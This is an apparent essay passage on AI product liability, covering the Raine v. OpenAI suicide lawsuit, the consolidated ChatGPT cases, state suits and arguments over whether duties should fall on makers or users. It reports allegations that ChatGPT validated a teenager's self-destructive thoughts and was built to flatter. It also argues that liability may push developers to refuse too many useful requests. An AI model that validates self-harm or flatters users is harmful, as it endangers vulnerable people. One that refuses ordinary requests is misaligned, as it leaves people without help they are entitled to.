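Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. Their first claim is for defective design and their second is for failure to warn. OpenAI denied liability and said that any cause of his death included his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (ThePrint).

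Misuse is a common defence in product law. A ladder's maker could raise it, for example, if someone was hurt using the ladder as a bridge between two roofs. Under California's standard jury instructions, the maker must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. That will be hard if the misuse was an unhappy teenager confiding in a program that responds sympathetically at any hour. A ban in the terms of use doesn't help much, because a company that forbids something has usually foreseen it. Even if the use was foreseeable, a court may still reduce the damages because of the user's own fault.

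No court has ruled on the merits. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re* (2026) joined *Raine* with 11 other cases in February, over the Raines' objection, and halted them until a judge took charge of the group. The allegations in the petition for that order concern design choices such as ChatGPT's persistent memory, humanlike manner and tendency to flatter. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases the petition describes concern deaths, and warns that the petition is a partisan account.

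OpenAI faces a different kind of claim over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, because the victims were not its customers. One widow alleges that the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT should have alerted the company. OpenAI answered that it couldn't have known what he planned, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026). In October it added that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). By late November it was asking the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims.

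The first of these answers is about foresight, and it is serious if the conversations looked like many innocent ones. The claim that ChatGPT isn't a product is harder to reconcile with Altman's comparison of intelligence to electricity. The law treats electricity as a product in Europe and California, and although it doesn't in Ohio, a power company there still has to take reasonable care.

State governments have sued as well. On 14 October, eight attorneys general filed separate but closely coordinated complaints against OpenAI that share long passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). These claims partly avoid the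 dispute over products, since a company can also mislead customers about a service.

### The case for regulating uses

People who would place duties mainly on uses have a good argument about incentives. Suppose an answer about a medicine is worth $20 to the person who asks, earns the developer two cents and has a one in 100,000 chance of causing harm worth $100,000. The expected harm is $1, so the answer is well worth giving. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose 98 cents on average by answering, so it would do better to refuse. FIRE predicts this result and fears that practical answers about health or household chemicals would disappear first.

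The argument is strongest against making developers pay for every harm that follows from an answer. Liability for defects is narrower, because a reasonably safe answer can lead to harm without being defective. But courts make mistakes, lawsuits are expensive even for the winner, and a developer that can't predict which answers judges will find defective may refuse too many requests.

Open research is another reason to limit suppliers' liability. A university that publishes a model's weights earns nothing from them and can't monitor how strangers use them. If it were liable for all those uses, it would probably stop publishing, and other researchers would find it harder to examine how models work. The EU's directive partly addresses this concern by exempting free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

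Altman made a broader case for innovation when he told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*. Societies accept some deaths in exchange for cars, but that doesn't mean carmakers may leave out the brakes, or that the people who benefit are the ones who suffer the harm.

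### The case for regulating makers

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a rule for deciding when leaving out a precaution is careless. In a slightly modern form, a company should take a precaution that costs *C* if

*C* < Δ*P* × *L*

where Δ*P* is the reduction in the probability of an accident and *L* is the loss if it happens. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi later argued that the law should often put the cost of accidents on whoever can prevent them most cheaply.

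For some harms, the developer can plainly prevent the harm at lower cost than users can. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous combination of cleaning products, and retraining it would cost $5 million. If each of its 100 million users instead spent one minute looking up the answer elsewhere, that would take about 1.7 million hours, or $33 million at $20 an hour. This would also work only if all the users knew they had to check, whereas the developer can test the model and correct the mistake for everyone.

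The user, or the business that builds on the model, is better placed to prevent other harms. A clinic knows which of its patients are children and whether a nurse reads the model's advice before anyone acts on it, while the developer may know neither. The case for holding developers responsible therefore supports only some duties, such as testing for tendencies that show up across many customers, and the clinic remains responsible for how it uses the model.

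Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that companies already have such duties under longstanding law, including product liability. The Los Angeles Times also quotes the law professor Zephyr Teachout, who complains that people treat the matter as settled when OpenAI says it didn't intend various harms. Under *Cox*, intent does nearly settle the matter. But negligence depends on what a company should have done, and strict liability doesn't require even negligence.

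### Shared liability and blame

Users keep their own duties when the law also puts duties on makers. Suppose a hacker exploits a flaw in a heating controller's software and floods a house. Under the European Union's directive, the hacker's act doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the owner. The manufacturer may have a claim against the hacker under national law, and the hacker can still go to prison. If the owner's own fault contributed to the flood, the court may reduce what the manufacturer owes.

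The owner can recover only €100,000 in all, so if one party pays more of the compensation, the others pay less. But one party's blame doesn't reduce another's. A man who used a chatbot to plan a murder is no less guilty if a court finds that the chatbot's maker was careless.

AI agents complicate the division, because there may be nobody who chose the harmful step. A post on Techdirt's *negligence* page describes an August 2026 ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court that, under the federal hacking law, a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing". According to the post, it is difficult to work out which person. It could be the user, the business that built the agent, the developer, or perhaps more than one of them.

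We can't draw moral conclusions directly from any of these rules. A power company can be strictly liable for a surge that no amount of care would have prevented, because it can spread the cost over all its customers and the injured family can't. This liability doesn't make electric current any less neutral. Other results depend on the wording of a statute, as the two Anthropic rulings did. If a court eventually holds that ChatGPT is a defective product, the ruling will show that OpenAI owes compensation, but it won't show that the model embodies a value.

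A court can also find a supplier not liable without finding that it behaved well. The Supreme Court held that Cox, an internet provider, wasn't liable for its subscribers' copyright infringement, but it didn't endorse Cox's practice of cutting off far more subscribers for unpaid bills than the 32 it cut off for repeated infringement.
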